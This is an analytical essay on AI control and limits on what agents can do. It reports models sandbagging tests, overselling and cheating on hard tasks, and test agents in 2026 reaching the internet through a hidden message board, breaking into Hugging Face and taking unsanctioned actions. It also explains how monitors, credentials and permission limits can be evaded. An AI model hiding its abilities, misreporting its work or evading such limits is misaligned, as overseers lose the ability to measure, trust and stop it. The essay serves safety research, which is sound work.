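Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* discusses how pessimistic safety tests should be. Shlegeris's control research often assumes that AIs are always trying to subvert the safeguards, know exactly how they are set up, and can coordinate across all their copies. It also assumes they can attack at precisely chosen rates, such as once in 10,000 opportunities. Safeguards that work under these assumptions should also work if the assumptions are false.

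Shlegeris compares this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But he doesn't think most of the risk from misaligned AI comes from situations in which all his assumptions hold. The first dangerous AIs may well be less competent. In one study, researchers needed a complicated computer optimisation to find the AI's best rate of attack, and he thinks it is basically absurd to suppose the AI could have done this in its head.

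This research assumes the worst about an AI's motives but measures its ability. In the original control experiments, some of the harmful code that the researchers' system generated got past every check. The researchers measured how often this happened and used the rate as a cautious estimate of risk. If they had assumed that an AI would always find the perfect attack, they could never have shown that any useful system was safe. The ceiling in the purchasing example treats the agent's motives and ability in the same way.

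A cautious ceiling can still lead a company to choose the wrong measures. Suppose the purchasing agent's true q is 0.02 and its p is 0.05, so the actual risk is 0.1%, a fiftieth of the 5% ceiling. The company can afford either a tighter spending cap, which would cut p to 0.04, or a better handover process, which would halve q because the agent would lose less by stopping. The cap would lower the ceiling to 4% and the actual risk to 0.08%. The better handover would lower the actual risk to 0.05% but leave the ceiling at 5%, so a company that looked only at the ceiling would see no benefit in it and choose the cap.

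Shlegeris has a similar concern about measures that work only if an AI is less capable or less determined than his pessimistic assumptions allow. Some of these measures seem to help a lot for little effort, and he thinks it would be a shame not to use them. He recommends basing most of the work on the pessimistic assumptions and then giving such measures some extra weight, though he admits this is ad hoc. He thought that about half of control research should make the pessimistic assumptions.

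He had also become less enthusiastic about them over the previous year. Their great advantage was that they made it easier for a developer to show outsiders that its AI was safe, and he no longer expected most developers to try. That doesn't make a ceiling on the risk less accurate, and a company deciding whether to use an agent may still want to know how high the risk could be if it has misjudged the agent's motives.

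### Harm that a successful shutdown doesn't prevent

The ceiling applies only when somebody gives an order and the agent defeats it. A purchasing agent with a p of 0.05 could still overpay suppliers for six months before anyone told it to stop. OpenAI noted in July 2026 that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Pausing access can prevent further unwanted actions but doesn't undo those already taken.

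Shlegeris and Greenblatt want to ensure that a scheming AI won't cause a catastrophe before people catch it, whether or not anyone has ordered it to stop. This goal is broader than preventing an AI from defeating interruptions. They count catching the AI as a success even if its attempt was serious, because clear evidence of misalignment would make developers much more likely to shut it down until they had a credible solution. This only helps if the shutdown works, so limiting an agent's capacity to resist shutdown is an important part of their plan, but it doesn't replace the rest.

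Their plan also leaves out a lot of ordinary bad work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt wrote that, in his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their results on difficult tasks that were hard to check, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. When he pushed them through very hard tasks with little supervision, they also quite often cheated without making this clear.

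Greenblatt suspects that training had rewarded the models for looking successful. He doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work or pursuing a coherent hidden goal. He was using them in unusually demanding ways, so most users would probably see these problems less often. But an agent like this could do considerable damage without resisting shutdown. If the purchasing agent writes convincing reports about a badly run warehouse, managers may see no reason to shut the agent down.

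### Wentworth's case against control research

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks this kind of failure makes control research much less valuable than its supporters believe. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) starts from a simple two-stage model. Developers first build AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. They then build superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower people unless somebody has already solved some hard alignment problems.

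Control research mainly aims to stop AIs in the first stage from deliberately subverting their developers, but Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes in the second stage. In what he considers the typical path to disaster, a developer asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI doesn't scheme or resist shutdown, but it produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The developer can't safely test the answer by building a superintelligence, so it believes the answer and goes ahead.

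Asking an AI to help with alignment could fail in many ways. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, the criticism might sound good but miss a fatal flaw. Even if they establish that the AI isn't scheming, its answer could still be wrong. Adding more stages doesn't solve the problem, because each generation of AI then has to help align the next, all the way up to superintelligence.

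Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a fairly sensible estimate of the chance that an early AI successfully schemes, but he argues that this is a small part of the total risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% in the first stage and 80% in the second. People then have a 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, chance of getting through both. Perfect control in the first stage would raise this only to 20%, while cutting the second-stage risk from 80% to 70% would raise it to 27%. These figures leave out how hard each improvement is to make, which also affects how researchers should divide their time.

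Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of the main limitations of control but a very unconvincing argument for giving it less than about 20% of safety research. It seemed clearly good to him to prevent early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and he thought sceptics should have to explain why people could ignore that danger. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of the control agenda, although he and his colleagues had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. He thought control would probably also reduce the risk from moderately superintelligent systems.

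Another commenter worried that techniques for getting useful research out of AIs would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Shlegeris didn't say this objection was wrong, but answered that it also applies to anything else that gives AI developers more options at that stage. He still thought that developing ways to use AI more safely while losing less of its usefulness was a good bet. He added that control was one research direction and not a complete plan.

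About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the disagreement was still unresolved. He expected scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite. They had identified this as the crux but had never debated it.

Wentworth's criticism is a good reason not to treat control as a solution to AI risk in general. It doesn't undermine the ceiling on defeated interruptions, because he is arguing about which dangers are largest, not whether limits would stop an agent from resisting. The company with the purchasing agent could likewise ask whether it stands to lose more from bad orders or a failed shutdown. Bad orders might well cost more overall, but an expiring login could still be worth having because it is cheap.

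Greenblatt's more recent view falls between the two. He calls a future in which capable AIs do sloppy work that looks good "Slopolis", and by April 2026 he thought it was the more likely outcome around the time AI research becomes fully automated. He described his concern as pretty similar to Wentworth's, but was more optimistic that some employees at AI companies would notice the problem and that people could mitigate it. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would greatly diminish within a year, though he expected similar problems to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

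He was less worried about scheming in the near term, partly because current models do most of their extended reasoning in text that people can read. He thought this would likely change before AI research is fully automated, as models become able to reason at length or store memories in forms people can't understand. Either way, he expected to become very worried about scheming once models are much more capable, which is also when he and Shlegeris expect control to stop working.

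## When an agent's ability cannot be measured or bounded

The 5% ceiling on the purchasing agent's risk came from an estimate of p. If that estimate is wrong, the ceiling is wrong too. The case for capacity limits therefore depends on how well people can measure what an agent can do.

### How an inability argument works

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. In an inability argument, the main claim is that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm in question.

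*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method for arguing that a model is incapable of causing a particular harm. Developers pick a path to harm, such as a cyberattack, decide how capable a model would have to be to follow it, and tie that threshold to a score on a set of tests. If the model scores below the threshold, they conclude that it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Some of the evidence can come from tests for misuse by people, because a model too poor at hacking to do damage in a skilled person's hands probably can't do that damage alone either.

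For the purchasing agent, the claim might be that it can't keep its access after its login expires. The argument is that it would have to find a second login or talk a manager into renewing the first. For evidence, testers instruct the agent to try both, and it fails 59 times in a row. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 59 attempts less than one time in twenty, so the company can be fairly confident that p is below 0.05.

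Using tests to measure an agent's ability to resist shutdown assumes that the agent will try as hard in the tests as it would outside them, and that the testers will think of the methods it would use.

Shah and colleagues also describe a more general inability argument. To pursue a hidden goal, a model has to understand its own situation, see that hiding the goal would help, and act subtly enough to avoid detection. If tests show that it can't do at least one of these things, developers don't need a separate test for each kind of damage it might do. But models will probably acquire these general abilities before specific dangerous ones, so this argument would stop working sooner. Shah and colleagues thought both kinds of inability argument suited the models of 2025 but warned that such arguments "may stop applying soon".

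Inability arguments are also harder to maintain for AI than for an aircraft. Engineers design a control system to a specification and know how its parts behave. With AI, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, and these abilities can change with the prompt or with further training. If a company rents its model, the provider may also update it without notice, and the 59 failures would then have come from a model the company no longer uses.

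### Why a model might hide its ability

A misaligned model will probably have an incentive to undermine its tests, because it can achieve its goal only if it is deployed. If the purchasing agent shows that it can talk managers into renewing its login, the company will tighten the renewal process, which it may leave alone if the agent seems unable to persuade them. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and because of it, a measurement of ability can depend on the agent's motives.

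There is some evidence that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which models did so on simple tests that gave them a reason to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) think basic monitoring would probably detect sandbagging in current models, but they note a growing awareness of how fragile that monitoring is.

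A model can also conceal an ability without meaning to deceive. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppresses it. Training against open refusals might likewise teach a model to underperform quietly. Carlsmith lists more mundane problems, such as flawed benchmarks, too little suitable data for fine-tuning, and not knowing which abilities to look for.

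Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do, whatever is holding it back. Testers can improve the prompt, give the model better tools, or train it on the task. Shah and colleagues think some methods are harder to subvert than others. Reinforcement learning relies partly on the model's cooperation, because it can only reward good actions the model has tried. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on correct examples, so a sandbagging model would have to somehow resist being changed by the training. Shah and colleagues recommend using several methods and comparing the results.

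### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well these methods work. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless a particular cue was present, so the researchers knew their full ability. The other three were benign, though some had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had made them.

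The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model of the five correctly. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Team's estimate without training access | With training access |
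|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After the first round, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example of the task restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team also ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking challenges. Later analysis suggested that with more time the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew, though some false alarms would have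 been hard to avoid.

To estimate p, the company can train a copy of its agent on a correct example and use the higher score, even if it doesn't know why the agent scored badly. If the agent wasn't deliberately scoring badly and the training taught the copy something new, the company will overestimate p and restrict the agent more than necessary, but this is safer than underestimating p.

A correct example can be hard to get. It has to come from a task where the model is sandbagging, because training on other tasks did not work. An expert can write one for a science question, but to show an agent how to get around the company's permission settings, the testers would first have to find a way around them. Fine-tuning on a few examples also won't reveal what the agent could do with better tools.

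The results also call for caution because the researchers had trained these models to underperform, and it may be harder to elicit the full abilities of a model that sandbags because of its own goals. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and most of the tests had clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often their methods would work in general, because they had only one team of testers and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. They recommend training models on the evaluation task as a short-term remedy and researching whether it will keep working.

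### Looking inside the model

Other methods change the model's internal workings. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights lowers a normal model's scores but often raises a sandbagging model's scores at first. This is presumably because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability. Taylor and colleagues tried a related technique after their game and it showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

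Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) describe a more precise method in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which reads a shared set of numbers and adds to it. They propose that early layers add a signal to underperform along one direction in these numbers, and that a later layer reads the signal and determines the answer. Resetting the signal between those two points should restore the honest answer. If testers reset it too early, later layers add it again, and if they reset it too late, the answer is already set.

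They tested this on three small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that answered multiple-choice science questions badly under certain conditions, some because of a prompt and others because of training. Resetting the signal at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs. The median run recovered 96% of the hidden accuracy.

Single-layer edits failed completely on another type of lock, which affected the model's internal state across many layers. The researchers instead saved the internal traces left by a password that made the model answer honestly, then fed those traces back to the model while it answered questions without the password. This restored full performance in all three models.

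It is less clear how much this would help a company with an unfamiliar agent. Tan and colleagues found the direction of the signal by comparing each model's internal state on 40 questions under honest and sandbagging conditions. An auditor who isn't sure whether an agent is sandbagging may have no honest condition to compare with. The second method needed a password, but the results depended surprisingly little on the password's content. An auditor might therefore not need the exact one.

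These experiments still support the claim that ability is easier to measure than motive. One correct example recovered the hidden ability of a 70-billion-parameter model, and no comparable method can reveal a model's real goal. But p can set a ceiling on risk only if it is accurate, not just more accurate than a guess about motives.

### Tests that run out of room

Even a model that tries its best can be too capable for the available tests. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026 METR said that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Measuring a horizon of 200 hours would require tasks that take an expert five working weeks, and people to do them for comparison.

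METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain these estimates have become. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a security expert would need 40 hours to find a way around the company's permission settings. If METR's tasks are a good guide to this kind of work, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours would probably fail, while one with a horizon of 71 hours would probably succeed. The company therefore can't tell whether p is above or below one half.

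It isn't obvious how to score cheating for this purpose. A model that cheats on a programming task hasn't shown that it can write the program. But finding an unintended way to pass is quite similar to finding a gap in the company's permissions, so counting every such run as a failure could hide the skill the company is worried about.

Measurements of an agent's ability can quickly go out of date. An agent that can copy itself to another machine might keep running after the company shuts down the original. In AISI's tests of the skills needed for self-replication, models' success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that these results don't show that models could replicate themselves in real conditions.

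One reason for the caution is that a successful escape would require several steps in a row. If it took five steps and an agent had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. If its chance at each step rose to 90%, that figure would rise to 59%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can retry failed steps and failures at different steps may have the same cause. But they show that steady improvement on separate skills can produce a sudden increase in p.

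### What measurement error does to the ceiling

The company can include its doubts about a test in the ceiling. Suppose it thinks p is 0.05, but there is a 10% chance that the tests missed something and p is really 0.9. The chance that an agent determined to resist would succeed is then:

(0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.135

So the ceiling is 13.5% rather than 5%, and two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the tests were badly wrong. This ceiling is higher than the 9.7% risk from relying on the motivation fix alone, which was calculated with p at 0.9 from the start.

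The next table shows how the ceiling depends on the measured p and on the chance that the true figure is 0.9:

| Chance the tests were badly wrong | Ceiling if measured p is 0.05 | Ceiling if measured p is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 22% | 18.8% |

If there is a 10% chance that the tests were badly wrong, tightening the limit until the measured p falls from 0.05 to 0.01 only lowers the ceiling from 13.5% to 9.9%. Halving the chance of a bad error, with the limit unchanged, would lower the ceiling further, to 9.3%. A company in this position should probably spend its next month testing the limit in new ways rather than making it stricter.

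In Redwood Research's 2024 essay, Shlegeris and Greenblatt allowed for error by raising a measured rate of under 1% to between 5% and 20%. If the measured rate is exactly 1%, this is equivalent to assuming a chance of roughly 4% to 21% that the testers missed an attack that works nine times in ten. The 10% in the example is therefore about as pessimistic as the allowance made by the method's own supporters.

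Sandbagging makes this worse, because an agent with bad motives is also the most likely to have misled the testers. The company had estimated a 20% chance that its motivation fix failed, with q at 0.5 if it failed and 0.01 if it worked. With an accurate p of 0.05, using both the fix and the limit leaves a risk of about 0.5%. If the tests have a 10% chance of being badly wrong regardless of the agent's motives, the risk is about 1.5%. If they are instead badly wrong in half the cases where the fix has failed, and never when it has worked, the overall chance of a bad error is still 10%, but the risk rises to 4.8%.

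A company can also overestimate p, because an agent that does well in a simplified test may struggle with the company's real network. This is reassuring about the average, but it doesn't help much with the ceiling, which depends mainly on the rare case where p is much higher than measured.

### Strategies people would not think of

The second assumption in interpreting the agent's 59 failures was that the testers had thought of the methods it would use. Carlsmith considers anticipating such methods the central difficulty in restricting what advanced AIs can do, because they might use superhuman strategies, which people couldn't foresee or couldn't recognise in progress.

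The two possibilities defeat different safeguards. If people can't come up with a strategy, they can't test for it or block it in advance, though they might still notice it in progress. If they can't recognise it in progress, a clerk could review every message the purchasing agent sends and approve them all. Shah and colleagues use AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to illustrate the problem of judging a more capable system. A person watching it play may be unable to tell whether a move is good.

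Carlsmith adds that reviewers may not be able to check enough actions, even if they would recognise a bad one. Suppose the company reviews a random 10% of the agent's actions, and a plan to stay running takes three actions. There is a 73% chance that the company reviews none of the three.

Failing to find an attack has misled researchers before, with much simpler systems. Shah and colleagues describe defences, published in 2018, that were meant to stop people from fooling image-recognition programs with altered images. Within months, another group had designed stronger attacks that completely defeated six of the seven defences it examined and partly defeated the seventh. Shah and colleagues say such stress tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at guaranteeing that none exist.

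Developers can't make a superintelligence safe by limiting its skills. Superintelligence in Carlsmith's sense covers every cognitive task, so an AI kept bad at persuasion would not be one. Limiting skills can, however, keep developers from building a superintelligence.

This follows from the definition and doesn't show that limits on skill are useless. Carlsmith notes that it could still matter how much better than people a superintelligence is at hacking, especially if it faces other AIs that are also better than people.

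### Wide margins

One response is to leave a wide margin for error. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers extra advantages when they try to break safeguards against misuse, because a real attacker might put in more effort. For example, the testers might have full knowledge of the safeguards or face weakened versions of them. It also helps if the testers didn't build the safeguards, because the builders may overlook the same flaws in testing that they overlooked in design.

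The company could do the same by giving its agent a list of every account in the permission system and several attempts at each. If the agent still succeeds less than 5% of the time, it would probably succeed much less often in ordinary conditions.

A wide margin works well against ordinary error, such as a slightly clumsy prompt or a model somewhat better than its score, but badly against a model that is holding back, which might ignore the list of accounts and score zero. The testers would have to elicit the model's full ability first. Testers also can't size a margin for a superhuman strategy, because nobody knows how much they have missed.

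Some limits depend less on measuring the agent's skill. A spending cap that the bank enforces applies however skilled the agent is, unless it can break into the bank's systems or persuade somebody to raise the cap. The company still has to estimate the chance of that, but it has fewer routes to consider than if it let the agent spend freely and relied on the agent being bad at finding servers to rent.

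### Forecasts of ability

Another reply is to predict an agent's ability as well as test it. Carlsmith suggests basing the prediction on the model's training data, its other skills, and scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training. Such a prediction doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in any one test. Shah and colleagues recommend watching for results that break the trend. If three successive models improved steadily at hacking and the fourth did much worse, sandbagging would be one possible explanation.

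Forecasts also give developers time to prepare. Google DeepMind's approach is to estimate when models will reach a dangerous threshold and have safeguards ready by then. This approach assumes that general ability won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Even if that is true, the growth could take little calendar time, because AI systems that automate research could speed it up a great deal.

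This is a reasonable assumption about ability in general, but p could still rise abruptly for a particular agent, as it did in the five-step example. Forecasts are also only as reliable as the tests they are based on. If METR can't measure the newest models reliably, it has no reliable recent data point from which to extend the trend. And if several generations of models had all hidden the same skill, the trend would still look smooth and wouldn't reveal that skill.

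### Using weaker systems

One of the replies Carlsmith finds most promising is to focus on AIs that aren't superintelligent. He hopes there is a range of ability in which AIs can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take, but can still greatly help people deal with more powerful systems. If people can at least recognise every strategy such an AI might use, the problem of superhuman strategies goes away.

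Nobody knows how wide that range is. AIs don't improve evenly, so one that is roughly human-level overall might be far better than people at a few things, and some of its strategies might be undetectable. A purchasing agent that makes silly mistakes about warehouse space could still be extremely good at finding gaps in permission settings.

Using weaker models to check stronger ones also requires the company to know which models are weak enough to trust. Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed sorting models by capability tests and treating any that do well enough as possibly scheming. The company would then trust a model that deliberately did badly on those tests. This wasn't a serious worry for GPT-4, but the company would need separate evidence that a newer model couldn't have manipulated its score.

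As the most capable models improve, the gap between their abilities and those of any system people can trust also grows. Shlegeris and Greenblatt therefore expected that control techniques would eventually become ineffective or unaffordable, and that nobody could test them reliably. Carlsmith hopes that people can narrow the gap by combining many weaker or more specialised systems until together they outperform any person. If that fails, the overseers will need help from AIs they don't trust. Such an AI might collude with the AI it monitors or leave a weakness in the safeguards it was supposed to test. Carlsmith calls relying on such help to contain a superintelligence "extremely dicey".

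## How growing access and dependence weaken limits on long-running agents

A spending cap that the bank enforces works even if nobody has measured the agent's skills correctly, but only while the company leaves the cap unchanged. Premise 4 in the argument for capacity limits is that people can keep an agent's ability to resist low enough without giving up too much. Over a six-month run, the difficulty is mostly in keeping it low. On its first day, the purchasing agent has a few carefully chosen permissions, and nobody relies on it. Six months later, the model is the same, but it has more permissions and the factory can't easily do without it.

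### Five limits and their costs

Under least privilege, an old principle of computer security, an agent gets only the access its job requires. The purchasing agent can read stock levels and place orders, but it can't open the permission settings, so it can't use an account that administrators forgot to close. The drawback is that the agent has to wait for a manager whenever it needs something nobody foresaw, such as the customs records for a delayed shipment.

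Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of restricting agents' permissions, using synthetic office tasks from an invented company. Baseline exposure was that of an agent with all fifteen possible permissions, each weighted by how dangerous it is. Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need reduced this exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it required increased the reduction to 84.4%.

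However, 21% of the tasks then lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes those mistaken removals. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, made this mistake in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting but granted more access that the tasks didn't need. Noyan's standard for real use, set before the experiment, required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that the task needed, be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings.

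The purchasing agent's weekly login is an expiring credential. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends a stricter version, in which a separate service issues the agent a short-lived credential for each operation. Expiry cuts off an agent that ignores a stop order, and it can also cancel stray access the agent has picked up. But if the purchasing agent's login lapses over a long weekend, no orders go out on Monday morning. After this happens once, the manager may well make renewal automatic, and then the login no longer expires in practice.

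A spending cap limits what the agent can buy to protect itself, but any cap high enough for a few pallets of cardboard is also high enough to rent a small server. The company therefore also has to restrict whom the agent can pay. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes an authorisation system designed to enforce both limits by blocking any payment whose amount or recipient differs from what the task calls for.

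A spending cap makes the company miss some discounts. Suppose a supplier offers 15% off a $60,000 order until midnight, but the agent's cap is $40,000. The company misses a $9,000 saving. The next morning the manager raises the cap to $60,000, and nobody has a reason to lower it again.

The company can also give the agent bounded tasks, such as restocking one warehouse for one week, after which the run ends and a new one begins. This makes stopping routine and makes it harder to carry out a plan that takes months. But each new run starts without information about which suppliers deliver late, unless the previous run leaves notes. Those notes will probably get longer over time, and an agent with a plan could use them to pass it on to the next run.

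A boundary that exists only in the agent's instructions is much weaker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on real incidents, each with a definite limit on what the agent was allowed to do. The agents exceeded that limit in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Ordinary job pressures caused more of these violations than malicious instructions did. Asking the person in charge before finishing could help an agent stay within its limits.

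Finally, the company can bar the agent from starting copies of itself. Then it can't leave a copy running after it is shut down or make many attempts at once. The ban has to cover scheduled scripts too, since a script could keep placing orders after the shutdown. Without copies to help it, the agent has to contact 200 suppliers one after another in the week of the annual stocktake. If the company allows helpers for that week, the easiest way to set them up is to give each one the main agent's full permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a helper shouldn't receive broader authority than its part of the task requires.

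### How exceptions pile up

Each of these exceptions was reasonable when the manager made it, but few of them end. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and permissions between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it or letting it lapse. Agents that start afresh for each task avoid the problem because their permissions reset. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents in commercial or public use and found that a user's approval can carry over to later tasks and sessions and let the agent skip a request for consent.

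Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, call this privilege creep and propose a way to measure wider overexposure. At each step of a job, they count the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need at that step. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the stock levels, places an order and pays the invoice, and each step needs a different permission:

| How the agent gets its permissions | Unneeded permissions at each step | Total |
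|---|---|---|
| All three from the start | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Each when needed, expiring after the step | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Unless something also removes permissions, this approach corresponds to the middle row of the table. In 12 simulated workflows, Yu and colleagues found that granting permissions late halved the average total from 26 to 13. But it did not reduce the permissions left over after their last use, which accounted for 13 in both cases and are the larger worry in an agent that runs for six months.

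Suppose managers grant the purchasing agent one temporary permission a week and forget to remove one in five. After 26 weeks, it has about five left over. If each has an independent one in twenty chance of opening a way around a stop order, there is about a 23% chance that at least one does.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small test with a real model, Qwen2 7B, handling a simulated email job. After the model no longer needed its permission to send email, it received a message asking it to send another. It sent the email in all nine runs where it had kept the permission and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The model completed its assigned steps in every run, so expiry did not interfere with its work here. But the researchers knew in advance which permission each step required. A company has to guess, and Noyan's 21% gives some idea of the loss that guessing can cause.

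Agents can make the problem worse by choosing broad permissions when narrow ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that this was common in mainstream models and more so after a tool had temporarily failed. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents did it more than 30% of the time across 544 scenarios. A manager who checks the logs to see which permissions she can remove may then find that the agent used the broadest one last week, even though a narrower one would have been enough. In the experiments in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, training substantially reduced the habit without harming the models' general abilities.

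### Many attempts at a small chance of success

An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, even if it makes them before any stop order. A long-running agent can look for a second login at any time and save it to use if it is ordered to stop.

If a long-running agent has a 2% chance each week of getting a spare login unnoticed, the chance that it has one after 26 weeks is 41%. If the company cancels all spare logins every four weeks, the chance never rises above about 8%. Perhaps the best reason to put up with expiring credentials is that they regularly reset this accumulating risk to zero.

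The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, each with a 5% chance of success. If the 5% is instead the chance that there is a gap the agent could always exploit, 20 attempts are no more dangerous than one. An agent that learns from its failures would have a better chance than independent attempts would give it. The odds can also change with the agent's surroundings. In a company that grants a new exception every week, an attempt that failed in March might work in April.

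Noticing failures makes a large difference if it leads the company to end the run. Let d be the chance that the company notices a failed attempt and stops the agent before it can try again. The chance that the agent ever succeeds in up to n attempts is then:

p × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p at 5% and n at 20, this gives:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the run (d) | Chance that the agent ever succeeds |
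|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

Catching even one failure in ten roughly halves the risk, but the response has to be quick. Carlsmith points out that an AI might concentrate its bad actions in a period too short for anyone to react in time. If the purchasing agent makes 20 attempts in ten minutes and the company needs an hour to respond, d is effectively zero.

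Ending the run is also an interruption, so the agent might try to prevent it. The company would do better to use a method that doesn't depend on the access under suspicion, such as asking the bank to freeze the agent's account.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got past the controls around them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had given agents neither internet access nor a way to contact each other in many of the environments used to train these models, but by late May agents had found ways to get both. A security alert uncovered the activity on July 19, 68 days after the first known message.

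About 1,200 agents from separate test environments were on an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry with METR. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Any limit is more likely to fail with this many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, and their attempts were independent, there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. If agents can share discoveries, one success is enough for all of them, so the ban on communication was also protecting all the other limits.

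OpenAI's experience also shows why d should count only the failures that lead somebody to end the run. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were messaging each other and had forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant those findings were. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

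OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because a slow or uncertain investigation now leads to a pause. OpenAI had separately begun reviewing a long-running model's actions as a whole, which can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single step.

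In a different kind of incident, the UK's AISI detected unusual data transfers on July 28 during a routine test of hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters for hacking. The limit that failed was the scope of the test, which the agents could exceed without breaking out of anything. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Giving agents bounded tasks wouldn't solve that problem by itself, because the access remains after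 a run ends.

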